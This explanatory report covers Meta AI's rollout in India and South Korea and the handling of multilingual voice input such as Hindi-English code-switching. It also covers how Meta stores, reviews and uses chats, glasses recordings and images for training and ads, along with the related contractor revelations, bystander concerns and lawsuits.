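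ChatAI quotes Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, as arguing that people should not have to screenshot a sensitive conversation and upload it to an ordinary chatbot to get a summary. This is a good argument for people who already do that, since their friends' messages would otherwise go to a company that can read them. But Side Chat is much easier than taking screenshots, so more people will probably show their friends' messages to an assistant.

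Members who object can turn on Advanced Chat Privacy, a setting for each chat that blocks Side Chat. It also stops members from exporting the conversation and their phones from automatically saving its pictures and videos. WhatsApp leaves it off by default. Side Chat also doesn't work in chats with disappearing messages. WABetaInfo explained that Side Chat is blocked in both cases to respect what people wanted when they chose those settings.

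Deeplinks pointed out that any member can normally switch off Advanced Chat Privacy. A group's administrator can prevent this by disabling "Edit Group Settings" for everyone else in Group Permissions. Even then, a member can take a screenshot.

A viral post in 2025 claimed that Meta AI could read people's private chats unless they turned the setting on. Deeplinks called this false, because someone in the chat has to use an AI feature first. Leaving the setting off matters only if another member might use one, and with Side Chat, members have no obvious way to tell when someone does.

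These protections apply to WhatsApp. Meta said in its May update that it was testing side chats in group chats generally, but Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* promises Private Processing only for side chats on WhatsApp. Side chats in Instagram groups may not use the same system.

Meta's Muse agent may eventually get similar access. In October, Jagran's *WhatsApp में अब AI भी पढ़ेगा आपके पर्सनल मैसेज* (2026) reported that unreleased code pointed to a version of Muse that could read encrypted WhatsApp chats after the user set a PIN. Meta may never release this version, but if it does, it would be harder to keep the rule of forgetting everything at the end of a session, since an agent that spends days arranging a group holiday needs to remember who said they couldn't fly on Friday.

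## The launches in India and South Korea

Meta says it launched Meta AI in India in 2024, in English, as part of WhatsApp, Facebook, Messenger and Instagram. The assistant did not launch in South Korea until May 2026, almost two years later. That same month, Indian users, many of whom already had the assistant on their phones, got a new way to talk to it. Meta did not mention either country in its announcement of 12 May.

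### Which features India got

Press accounts disagree about which features launched in India. Lakshmi's *Meta AI is rolling out Muse Spark across its apps* presented the camera feature, the shopping search and new Indian voice languages as one update, and its introduction says that the Marketplace tools were coming to India. But The Mainstream's *Meta rolls out Muse Spark AI model in India* reported that Indian users had only the voice feature, in the standalone Meta AI app, and that Meta would add Live AI and shopping later in the year. The Bridge Chronicle's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark AI Assistant With Multilingual Voice Interaction Features* reported the same. An AI-generated summary in Vocolife's *Meta AI India* suggests that the newspaper Deccan Herald did too.

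The voice-only account is probably right. Lakshmi's article closely follows Meta's worldwide announcement, in which Meta rarely said where a feature was available, so a writer could easily assume that India had every feature. The voice-only limit is harder to explain unless it came from Meta. The three accounts that include it are so alike that they probably draw on one Meta statement, so they count as roughly one piece of evidence.

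The Mainstream's article could lead readers to think that Live AI is already available in India. It says the updated app "now supports" Live AI, then explains two paragraphs later that Indian users do not have it yet.

In mid-May, users in India could talk to the Meta AI app, switch languages mid-conversation and ask for cricket scores. The assistant could also generate images and show Reels and maps. Muse Spark had replaced Llama in the app and on the website, according to The Bridge Chronicle, and Meta planned to bring it to WhatsApp and its other apps in India soon.

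Some people in India may have heard spoken replies in the Meta AI app months before Muse Spark. India TV (2025) reported that Indian users could try only the app's text features when it came out in April 2025. That October, Meta (2025) announced an AI version of the actress Deepika Padukone's voice, in Indian English, for its glasses and the app, and wrote that users could choose it as the feature became available.

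### The features that were due later in the year

Live AI and the new shopping search do not appear to have launched in India by early December 2026. Meta's help page says users can tap a button to share their camera during a voice chat, and it lists Shopping among the assistant's modes. But it names no countries and says some features may be unavailable in the user's area, so some users in India may have one or both features.

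Meta has not explained why voice came first, but cost may be part of the reason. At the token rates Google publishes for its own live system, a camera session would use about 11 times as many tokens as sound alone, a considerable difference for a free service in a country with hundreds of millions of WhatsApp users. Shopping poses a different problem because the assistant would have to match one request to listings that Indian sellers write in several languages and scripts.

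Google already offered Indians something similar to Live AI. According to *Search Live comes to more Indian languages* (2026), Google launched Search Live in India in English and Hindi in 2025, letting people search by voice and camera. In March 2026, it extended the feature to every language and place where its AI Mode was available.

Meta's newer agent app, Muse, did not fill the gap. *Meta Muse not available in India* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that in October the Muse icon began to appear for some Indian users when they shared a Reel or post on Instagram. Tapping "Get app" led to a message that the app was not available in their country. The app was then available only in the US and Canada, and its voice mode, added in November, was limited to the US, according to Gangwar.

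### What it means to support a language

Lakshmi reported that Indian users could speak to Meta AI in English, Hindi or Bengali and switch between them during a conversation. Hindi and Bengali are natural choices because they have the most native speakers of any Indian languages. The other accounts of the launch mention several languages without naming them.

To hold a conversation in a language, a voice assistant has to recognise the words, judge when the speaker has finished, write a sensible answer and pronounce it. A product may recognise Bengali speech well but pronounce Bengali badly, and still list the language as supported.

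Meta AI began accepting typed Hindi in 2024, Deccan Herald reported. In October 2025, Meta announced what it called full support for Hindi on Ray-Ban Meta glasses, using tools from Sarvam, an Indian AI company. Wearers could ask questions, answer calls and texts, take pictures and control music in Hindi. Analytics India Magazine reported that another update to the glasses added Telugu and Kannada, starting with early access members.

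Bengali and Gujarati are on a separate list of languages that Meta offers on the glasses through partners. Wearers who use these languages may be unable to use Live AI, choose a voice, make calls or send messages, and they may wait longer for answers to questions about their surroundings.

| Product | Indian languages | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Typed Meta AI, 2024 | Hindi | No speech |
| Ray-Ban Meta glasses, October 2025 | Hindi | The user selects it in settings |
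| Glasses, through partners | Bengali, Gujarati and others | Live AI and some other features may be missing |
| Glasses, v21 update | Telugu, Kannada | Gradual release, early access first |
| Voice Conversations, May 2026 | Hindi, Bengali | Standalone app |
| Muse Voice Transcribe, September 2026 | Five, unnamed at launch | Transcription only |

Selecting Hindi in the glasses' settings sets the expected language before the user speaks. Voice Conversations has to identify the language from the speech itself, and speakers can switch languages from one word to the next.

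Google's comparable product, Gemini Live, supported more languages. Google began releasing it in Hindi in 2024, with eight more Indian languages to follow, according to the company's *Bringing AI to every Indian across our products*. More than 40% of people using Gemini in Indian languages already relied on voice. A Tamil or Marathi speaker had little reason to switch to Meta AI in May if it supported only English, Hindi and Bengali.

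### A sentence in Hindi and English

Code-switching is an ordinary way of speaking in Indian cities. Someone making plans for after a cricket match might say:

*Kal match ke baad station ke paas koi accha restaurant dikhao jo late tak open ho.*

In English, this means "Show me a good restaurant near the station that's open late, for after the match tomorrow." Word by word, it runs:

| Words | Literal meaning |
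|---|---|
| kal | tomorrow (or yesterday) |
| match ke baad | match after |
| station ke paas | station near |
| koi accha restaurant | some good restaurant |
| dikhao | show |
| jo late tak open ho | which late until open is |

Five of the 16 words come from English, but the grammar is Hindi throughout. "After" and "near" follow their nouns, and "late" and "open" fit into a Hindi clause. A system that split the sentence by language and processed each piece separately would get fragments such as "match" and "late", which mean little alone.

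"Kal" can mean tomorrow or yesterday. Here the speaker is asking for a restaurant to visit, so it must mean tomorrow. The recogniser can transcribe the word correctly without determining which day it refers to, but Muse Spark has to identify the right day before it checks opening hours.

"Paas" causes trouble earlier, because it sounds much like the English "pass". Speech recognisers combine how well a word fits the sound with how likely it is in context:

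score = fit to the sound × likelihood in context

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "pass" fits the sound slightly better than "paas", at 0.5 against 0.4. In a Hindi sentence, "paas" is very common after "station ke", so its likelihood might be 0.3, against 0.001 for "pass". Multiplying the two numbers for each word gives "paas" a score of 0.12 and "pass" 0.0005, so the recogniser chooses correctly. But if it has classified the speech as English because of the words "match" and "station", it might give "pass" a likelihood of 0.01 and "paas" 0.00001. Then "pass" scores much higher, although the sound is the same.

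This is why identifying the language before transcribing can be a mistake. Deciding early takes little compute and works well for people who speak one language at a time, but a model that keeps both languages as possibilities while transcribing is more likely to get mixed speech right.

### Borrowed words, accents and unfinished sentences

"Station" is a borrowed word that Hindi speakers use even when they are not mixing languages, and Hindi newspapers print it in Devanagari script as स्टेशन. "Late" and "open" are closer to switches into English, since everyday Hindi has its own words for both. But there is no clear line between borrowing and switching, so two careful people could transcribe the same recording differently.

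People also type Hindi in the Roman alphabet, often without fixed spellings. "Accha" (good) may appear as "acha" or "achha". When Meta AI added Hindi in 2024, Meta counted romanised Hindi as a separate language in its list of seven new ones. For a spoken request, the recogniser has to choose a script for every word, and inconsistent choices can make later steps harder. For example, a search for a restaurant's Roman name may fail if the transcript has it in Devanagari.

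Accents also change how English words are pronounced. Many Hindi speakers put a short vowel before "station", so it begins like "is". Bengali has no ordinary v sound, so its speakers often start "video" with something closer to a breathy b. A recogniser trained mostly on American English may transcribe these as different words, while one trained on Hindi or Bengali may be better suited to the local pronunciation.

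Bengali speakers can mix languages within a single word. In "meeting-ta cancel kore dao" ("cancel the meeting"), the Bengali ending "-ta", which means roughly "the", is attached to an English noun. A model limited to separate English and Bengali word lists could not match "meeting-ta" to an entry in either.

More training data that mixes Hindi and English would help, but it is harder to collect. Books and newspapers contain plenty of formal Hindi, in which the restaurant would be *der tak khula* (open until late). In conversation, people say "late tak open", but conversations are seldom carefully transcribed. A developer can have thousands of hours of Hindi and many more of English, but few examples of speakers switching between them.

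The restaurant request also makes turn-taking difficult. Hindi verbs usually come at the end, so "dikhao" ("show") is a strong sign that the request is complete, but here the speaker then adds the condition about opening hours. An assistant that answers immediately after "dikhao" will interrupt, or suggest places that close at nine. If it starts searching at that point but keeps listening, it can replace the search when it hears the condition.

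Finally, the assistant has to say its answer aloud. A reply to this request would probably be in Hindi with English restaurant names, and perhaps a street name in a third language, and the synthesiser has to pronounce them all in one voice. Meta labelled the Padukone voice as Indian English, so it is unclear whether it can read Hindi naturally. A user who chose it and then switched to Hindi might hear an odd accent or a different speaker.

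### Measuring mistakes in mixed speech

Word error rate can mislead with two scripts. If the reference transcript has all five English words in the restaurant request in Roman letters, and the model writes "match", "station" and "restaurant" in Devanagari, a simple comparison counts three substitutions:

3 / 16 = 19%

A model that correctly recognizes an English word can still be marked wrong for writing it in a different script from the reference transcript. Some researchers avoid this by accepting the word in either script. Without such a rule, part of a model's error rate may reflect only its spelling habits, and two models with different habits cannot be compared fairly.

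The average can also make a model look too good. If it gets only "late" and "open" wrong, its error rate is 2/16, or 12.5%, but it has missed two of the five English words and lost the condition about opening hours. A useful test of code-switching would report errors near the switches separately and include speakers from several regions, since an assistant that works well for speakers from Delhi may work poorly for speakers from Kolkata.

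Meta has not published such a test for Voice Conversations. Its later transcription model, Muse Voice Transcribe, supports five Indian languages and code-switching, but the launch report in Telangana Today (2026) does not name the languages or give their error rates. Hindi and Bengali are probably among the five. Indian languages made up a fifth of those Meta had validated at launch, which at least suggests that India was a priority.

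The model's first place on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which relies partly on European Parliament speeches and earnings calls, is weak evidence of how often it would mishear a mixed Hindi-English phrase like "late tak open". Meta first used the model for dictation, so even a good result in Hindi would not show how the phone app performs.

### South Korea gets the assistant

Meta AI launched in South Korea, in the app and on the website, in the same week as the May announcement. Joo (2026) reported on 14 May, in *"Finally landing in Korea"... Meta AI joins the AI chatbot battle*, that the Korean launch came about a year after the app's worldwide launch.

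Korean users got the assistant with Muse Spark from the start. It could search for information, analyse images, generate content and build simple web pages. Users could choose between quick answers and a slower reasoning mode, and the assistant could divide a large request among several subagents.

These are essentially the features Meta had launched in April. Joo does not mention interrupting the assistant, changing languages aloud or searching Marketplace. One Korean example, set at an airport snack stand, sounds like Live AI but does not show that Live AI had reached Korea. The user opens the app and points the camera at the stand, and the assistant ranks the products by protein. Meta used the same snacks in its April post, where the user takes a photo, so the Korean example is evidence of photo analysis.

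Koreans also couldn't use Meta AI inside Instagram, Facebook or Messenger, though users in the US and some other countries already could. Joo expected Meta to bring the assistant to those apps and to its glasses in Korea later.

### Korean language and culture

Meta said it was working to make the assistant reflect Korean culture, language and context so that it would feel more natural in daily life. The company gave no examples or test results.

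A lot of this work goes beyond translation. Korean verb endings show how formal the speaker is being and their relationship to the listener. If an assistant drafts a message to a user's manager in the style people use with close friends, that is a serious mistake, even if every fact in the message is correct. To choose the right style, the assistant needs information about the recipient that the user may not think to mention.

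Borrowed English words cause a different problem in Korean than in Hindi. In a Korean restaurant, "service" (*seobiseu*) can mean something given free, such as an extra dish. If a user photographs a bill and asks why one item costs nothing, an assistant that reads the text correctly but takes the word in its English sense may wrongly explain a service charge.

The examples in Joo's account, including the airport snacks and the family trip to Florida, are still American. A week on Jeju Island or a shelf of drinks in a Seoul convenience store would have tested the assistant's knowledge of South Korea, where it had just launched.

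### Why Korea waited

Meta gave no public reason for the delay in Joo's account. Language support is a plausible one. Llama 4, which ran the Meta AI app when it launched in 2025, officially supported 12 languages, including Hindi but not Korean or Bengali. Korea got Meta AI about five weeks after Muse Spark replaced Llama, and Bengali voice support arrived in India in the same month. The timing fits Meta having waited for a model that handled these languages better, but does not prove it. Models can often handle languages outside their official list, so Meta could have launched earlier with weaker Korean.

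Regulation is another possibility. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, less than four months before the launch. It requires companies that offer generative AI to tell users in advance that they are using it, and to label what it produces. Realistic fake images, sound and video must carry a notice that people can clearly recognise. Large foreign providers without an office in the country must appoint a local representative.

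Meta may have preferred to see the final rules before it launched. But the transparency duties are not especially hard for a chatbot to meet, since users of something called Meta AI already know roughly what it is. Labels on generated pictures take more work, because people can save the pictures and post them elsewhere. The government had also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposed fines, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. It is difficult to believe that this alone kept Meta out for a year. (Privacy law, which carries much larger penalties, is a separate question.)

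### A market with established rivals

Joo said global technology companies were already competing fiercely in the Korean market. ChatGPT was the hardest rival to displace. OpenAI said in 2025 that South Korea had more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States, and people who pay for one assistant need a good reason to start using another, even a free one. Google's Gemini was also competing there.

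In South Korea, Naver and Kakao had advantages that Meta usually has elsewhere. Naver runs the country's leading search service and develops its own language models. It also has maps, shopping and years of Korean reviews and blog posts that an assistant can draw on. Kakao runs KakaoTalk, the messaging app that nearly everyone in the country uses, and added ChatGPT to it in autumn 2025.

KakaoTalk is the bigger problem for Meta. In India, Meta can add its assistant to people's existing conversations because they are on WhatsApp. In Korea, those conversations are mostly on KakaoTalk, where members of a group chat can use ChatGPT without installing anything. Even if Meta brings every feature of Muse Spark to WhatsApp and Messenger, it won't reach most Korean group chats.

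Instagram, which is very popular in Korea, gives Meta a better opening there. Muse Spark can draw on public Instagram posts when someone asks about a café or a neighbourhood. Naver has plenty of competing material, but less of what young Koreans post on Instagram. Meta will be able to use this advantage much more easily once the assistant works inside Instagram.

Meta does not appear to have published user numbers for Meta AI in Korea since the launch, or for Voice Conversations in India. Without them, it is impossible to tell whether either launch has succeeded.

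### An existing audience and a new one

The two launches also need different measures of success. In India, Meta had to persuade people who already typed questions to the assistant in WhatsApp to speak to it instead. The share who still talk to it a month later would measure this better than app downloads, because many of those users could try the voice mode once and go back to typing. In South Korea, few people had used Meta AI at all, so even typed questions would be progress. The useful figure there would be how many people return to Meta AI when they also have ChatGPT.

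Meta had also been adapting its products to India for much longer than to South Korea. Before the May launch, it had announced live cricket updates on its glasses, pictures restyled for Diwali, and a test of payments under 1,000 rupees, in which the wearer looks at a QR code and says "Hey Meta, scan and pay." The payments go through a bank account linked to WhatsApp, an app Indians already use. Meta has no equivalent in South Korea, where it would have to develop local features while getting people into the habit of using such an app.

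## What Meta does with the speech, images and questions it collects

A person's country affects which features they get and what Meta may do with their questions. The device matters too, because Meta has a detailed notice about voice recordings from its glasses but does not seem to have published one for Voice Conversations or Live AI on the phone. Those features fall under the general rules in Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which the company updated on 23 July with details about AI agents and personalised AI.

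Under these rules, Meta can use spoken questions, camera sessions and shopping requests to train its models and, in most regions, to choose ads. It can also have people review some of them. Storage times and user controls vary more than these uses do.

| What the user sends | How long Meta keeps it | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken question, phone app | Recording "temporarily" in the history; no end date for the transcript | Delete the chats |
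| Spoken question, glasses | Up to one year | Delete recordings or turn off "Hey Meta"; in the EU, refuse storage |
| Live AI, phone app | No period given | Delete the chats |
| Live AI, glasses | No period given for images | Pause or end the session; delete the transcript |
| Shopping request | No end date for the chat | Delete the chats; adjust ad preferences |

### A spoken question

When someone speaks to the phone app, the recording appears in their history only for a while, but the written transcript stays, according to Meta's help page on removing chats. Meta does not say how many days the recording remains there or whether it is also removed from Meta's servers when it disappears from the history. Users can delete all their chats under "Data & privacy" in the app's settings.

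If the assistant can't answer a question, Meta sends it to outside partners, along with general information such as the user's region. Meta's policy used to say that it would not share identifying information, such as a username, unless the user had put it in a message. Naidu found in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (2025) that Meta removed that assurance in December 2025. The removal doesn't show that Meta has started sending usernames.

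The assistant can also remember personal details, such as a user being vegan. Meta warns that even after a user deletes a remembered detail, the assistant can still refer to it if it came up in a recent chat.

Meta stores recordings and transcripts from its glasses for up to a year by default, according to its *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025). Trained reviewers listen to some of the recordings, for example to check whether saying "next song" played the next song. Meta first changes the pitch of the voice, which makes the speaker harder to recognise but does not hide names or addresses mentioned in the recording.

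Glasses sometimes mistake other speech for "Hey Meta" and start recording. Meta deletes such a recording within 90 days of detecting the mistake. If Meta never detects it, the recording can stay for about a year, unless the owner finds and deletes it in the voice activity log. Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* warns owners that they will probably be surprised by how many recordings the log contains.

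Until April 2025, American owners could tell Meta not to store their recordings. Meta then removed that option and turned on camera use for Meta AI by default, according to an email quoted by MacRumors (2025). Meta told owners "You're still in control" because they could delete recordings or turn off "Hey Meta". Deleting a recording protects owners much less than refusing storage, because a reviewer may hear it first and deletion does not undo any training already done with it.

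Owners in the EU can still refuse storage, according to Engadget. Meta's notice for India describes what happens when storage "has been enabled", so Indian owners may have a choice too.

### A Live AI session

Photos that people take with the glasses normally stay on their own devices. When they ask Meta AI about what they see, the image goes to Meta, which can use it to improve its products and train its models, according to Meta's wearables policy (2025). A photo of a bank letter therefore normally stays private, but a contractor may see it if the owner asks the glasses to read the letter aloud. Engadget advises people to avoid the AI features around documents with personal details, which is sensible but hard for a blind person who bought the glasses partly to read letters.

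Live AI keeps the camera and microphone on throughout a session, so it can collect much more than a single question about a photo would. Engadget reports that Meta stores the captures and that they do not appear in the owner's camera roll. Meta tells users how to review and delete the transcripts but does not mention the images, so owners may have no way to check what the camera picked up. Meta has not published how many images it keeps, but if Live AI sampled one frame a second, a ten-minute session would produce 600.

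Owners can also choose to store ordinary photos and videos in Meta's cloud for 30 days. MacRumors wrote in 2025 that Meta could use media stored this way to improve its products. Meta has since told Engadget that it does not use the content of people's photos and videos for training or ads, whatever their cloud setting. This statement does not cover images sent to Meta AI.

On the phone, Live AI follows the same rules as everything else people send to the assistant. Meta's policy counts media as part of a prompt, along with questions and messages, according to Gizmodo's *Meta's New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads*. Someone using Live AI for help with a boiler should probably first move private papers, such as bank statements, out of view.

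Meta continuously adds people's interactions with its AI to its training data. It acknowledges that this data may include names and other personal details, though it removes identifying information from some of the data.

The rules have also loosened in Europe. Sunglass Hut's *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, a guide for shop staff, gives 27 May 2026 as the date Meta began training on EU residents' conversations with Meta AI. The year may be a misprint, since Meta had announced the same change for 27 May 2025.

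### A shopping request and the ads that follow

In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that it would use voice and text conversations with its AI to personalise content and ads from 16 December. In its example, someone who chats about hiking may see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. Meta argued that many people expect their interactions to make what they see more relevant. It pointed users to its ad preferences and feed controls, but did not offer a setting to keep AI chats out of personalisation altogether.

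The change applied in "most regions". Press reports at the time named the EU, the UK and South Korea as the exceptions. Meta hoped to extend the change everywhere. On its current help page, Meta says only that the practice depends on the user's region.

A request for a used desk under $150 within ten miles reveals what someone wants, what they can spend and roughly where they are. That information is worth much more to an advertiser than a "like" on a picture of a desk. Naidu found that Meta also collects the assistant's responses, the actions people request and their feedback, so rejecting a suggested desk could be informative too.

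Meta also personalises the assistant's answers using people's age, gender and interests, including how they interact with ads. Someone who lingers on an ad for oak furniture may see more oak desks in shopping mode, and may see more furniture ads after asking about those desks.

Meta says it does not show ads based on conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. This rule is hard to apply to shopping, because an ordinary product search, such as one for a blood pressure monitor, can also suggest something about the buyer's health. In its announcement, Meta did not extend the exclusion to recommended posts or model training.

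People who use Meta AI in WhatsApp have one useful way to limit personalisation. If they have not added WhatsApp to Accounts Center, which links a person's Meta accounts, Meta does not use those chats to personalise Facebook or Instagram. (Meta says it cannot read Incognito Chat or WhatsApp side chats at all.)

### How the assistant earns money

Meta earned about $160 billion from advertising in 2024, roughly 98% of its revenue. If using AI chats to target ads raised that by 1%, Meta would earn another $1.6 billion a year, even with no ads in the assistant. This gives Meta a strong reason to keep the assistant free and to use what people tell it.

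Referral fees from shopping mode would be a more direct source of income, if Meta charges them.

Meta also introduced paid plans in May 2026, according to Financial News' *Meta Launches $7.99-a-Month AI Subscription Plan, Half the Price of Rivals* (2026). The $7.99 plan is for heavy users of image and video generation or deeper reasoning, and a $19.99 plan offers more of both. The plans were first available in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia, in June, and the free version remained.

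A year of the cheaper plan costs

12 × $7.99 = $95.88

which is about twice the roughly $48 in advertising that Meta earned in 2024 for each person who used its apps on an average day. (Americans and Canadians bring in far more than that average.) A company that relied on subscriptions would have less need to learn from conversations. But the benefits that Financial News lists do not include greater privacy or an exemption from ad personalisation, so subscribers may be paying Meta twice, in money and in data.

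Zuckerberg told shareholders that month that Meta might rent out spare computing capacity, which would bring in income that doesn't depend on people's conversations.

### What the contractors saw

In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, working with the Kenya-based freelance journalist Naipanoi Lepapa, reported on human review of glasses footage. Workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, had labelled images and videos to help train Meta's AI. They described footage of people having sex, undressing and using the toilet, and some of it showed bank details. Fortune (2026) quoted one worker as saying, "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies."

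This probably affected more people than Fortune described, which was users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training. Meta asks permission to collect additional data about how people use the glasses, but its policy lets it use images and speech sent to Meta AI without that permission. The Decoder reported that users could not turn off the processing that the AI features need.

Meta replied that, like many companies, it sometimes uses contractors to improve people's experience, and that it filters the data to protect privacy. Filtering can remove a face or an account number, but it helps less when the whole scene is private. Some Sama workers saw identifiable faces despite the filtering, according to the complaint in a later US lawsuit.

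Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the report, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026), which cited the BBC. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people* reported that 1,108 workers received six days' notice. Meta's statements to Engadget show that it still uses contractors for this kind of review.

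### Children and teenagers

Meta does not allow children under 13 to use its glasses, and children aged 10 to 12 cannot log in to the Meta AI app with the accounts their parents create for them. The wearables policy has no separate storage or review rules for teenagers. Meta therefore appears to treat a 14-year-old's question to the glasses the same way as an adult's, storing it for up to a year and possibly having people review it.

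WhatsApp's newer restrictions on Meta AI for teenagers are a separate measure. Meta does not seem to have announced any limits specific to Voice Conversations or Live AI. Its age limit for the glasses applies only to the wearer, so a toddler can still appear on camera.

### People who never accepted the terms

The owner of the glasses has at least had a chance to read Meta's policies, but people nearby have not agreed to them. Meta's voice recordings include background sound, so they may contain a friend's side of a conversation. The friend has no log that shows the recording, and only the owner can delete it from their own log. On the phone, the audio system Meta described in 2025 could ignore other people's voices, but only after the sound had reached the server.

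Meta can also learn about people who were never near a device. Naidu noted that Meta's policy covers information that one person gives the assistant about another. For example, someone who asks for advice about a sister's divorce is sharing details of the sister's private life.

Sunglass Hut's guide makes users responsible for getting consent before they take photos or videos. That is reasonable for a portrait of a friend, but someone using Live AI in a busy station can't ask everyone who walks past.

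The main protection for bystanders is a white light on the front of the glasses. It flashes for a photo, blinks during a video and stays on throughout a Live AI session unless the wearer pauses it. TechRadar reports that a German privacy agency criticised the light as "not easily visible", particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight.

Some wearers also try to hide the recording light. The glasses won't start recording if something covers it, but for a long time they checked only at the start, so anyone could begin filming and then cover the light, as Schenck explained in *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026). Meta began releasing a fix in August, and TechRadar's testing confirmed that it worked.

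Other people have drilled out the light or paid someone to disable it. In July, Meta announced that it would disable the camera if it detected tampering (Moon, 2026, *Meta says it will disable the camera on its glasses*). Engadget found that companies still sell covers designed to block the light without being detected.

People who see the light still can't tell from it where the image is going. Someone might not mind appearing in a friend's holiday photo but object to a contractor labelling it. Meta describes the light as a signal for the camera, so it may not warn people whose voices the glasses record during an ordinary spoken question. A phone has no comparable light on the back, so bystanders may not be able to tell whether someone holding one up is using Live AI, taking a picture or reading a map.

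Face recognition would make the problem much worse, because a stranger wearing the glasses could identify people by name. In April 2026, EPIC (2026), a US privacy group, joined more than 70 organisations in urging Meta to drop plans to add face recognition to the Ray-Ban glasses. Sunglass Hut's guide states that Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses do not have this feature.

### Assistants that listen all the time

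The glasses have to monitor sound to detect "Hey Meta", but that is different from recording everything. According to Sunglass Hut's guide, they do not listen continuously unless the wearer starts a Live AI session.

Someone who asks 20 questions a day, with 10 seconds of sound for each, creates about 20 hours of recordings in a year. Glasses that recorded for 12 hours a day would create 4,380 hours, about 216 times as much. Most of the extra sound would come from ordinary life, including other people's conversations.

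Meta's newer products have made this worry more concrete. Le Fil IA's *Le nouveau modèle audio en temps réel de Meta* (2026), a machine-written French news summary, presents Muse Voice Transcribe as groundwork for agents that could follow real conversations through devices such as camera glasses. The model can separate more than 20 speakers, which would be as useful for tracking what everyone at a dinner table said as for taking notes from a meeting.

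In July, Tom's Guide's *I praised Meta's smart glasses privacy update yesterday* withdrew the previous day's praise because of Meta's "super sensing" glasses. Earlier press reports had described super sensing as a mode that keeps the cameras and sensors running for hours so that the assistant can remember what the wearer did. A recording light offers little protection in this mode because people would soon stop noticing a light that is on all day.

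### Lawsuits and investigations

Two lawsuits followed the Swedish report within weeks. In *Bartone v. Meta*, filed in a federal court in California on 4 March 2026, the plaintiffs challenge Meta's promise that its glasses are "designed for privacy", according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. A week later, Peter Canady sued Meta and Luxottica of America under federal and state wiretapping laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Luxottica Again Sued Over AI Smart Glasses Video Sharing* (2026).

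On 31 August, lawyers expanded the litigation to include bystanders. They argue that even people who agree to a recording have not agreed to let workers overseas inspect it, according to Hong's Fortune article *'Feeding the beast'* (2026). The News International's *Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns* (2026) counted more than 70 plaintiffs in September. Sellers's *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land* (2026) described a 230-page lawsuit that adds product-defect claims. These accounts may well describe the same expanded case.

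Consent will probably be central to the wiretapping claims. US federal law generally allows recording a conversation if one participant consents, but California requires everyone's consent if the conversation is confidential. A guest at a private dinner may therefore have a stronger claim in California than someone the glasses recorded on a crowded street.

Meta told Fortune, "We disagree with these allegations and will fight them."

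In late October, two Democratic senators opened an inquiry into whether the glasses capture sensitive images without consent and feed them into AI training, according to Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*. They asked Meta to explain how it reduces the risks (Dent, *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses*, 2026). The Next Web also reported investigations by regulators in the UK and Kenya.

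The digital rights group HateAid filed a criminal complaint in Germany in August over Meta's AI glasses. It targets the management of Meta, units of the eyewear maker EssilorLuxottica and several retailers, according to Reuters' *German advocacy group lodges criminal complaint over Meta AI glasses* (2026). Such a complaint asks prosecutors to investigate and is not a criminal charge.

On 24 November, Germany's federation of consumer organisations said it had sued EssilorLuxottica in Berlin and planned to sue Meta too. The headline of Geo News' *Meta, Ray-Ban face lawsuit in Germany over smart glasses* (2026) reads as if both suits had already been filed. The federation argues that sellers do not adequately warn buyers that using the glasses could break European data protection law. It wants products that people can use lawfully, which directly challenges the practice of leaving consent up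 to the wearer. Neither company was immediately available for comment.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on any of these claims, which concern the glasses, not the phone app. Meta has similarly broad rights over what the camera captures when people use Live AI on the phone, but this has not led to a comparable case, perhaps because people are more used to being around phone cameras.
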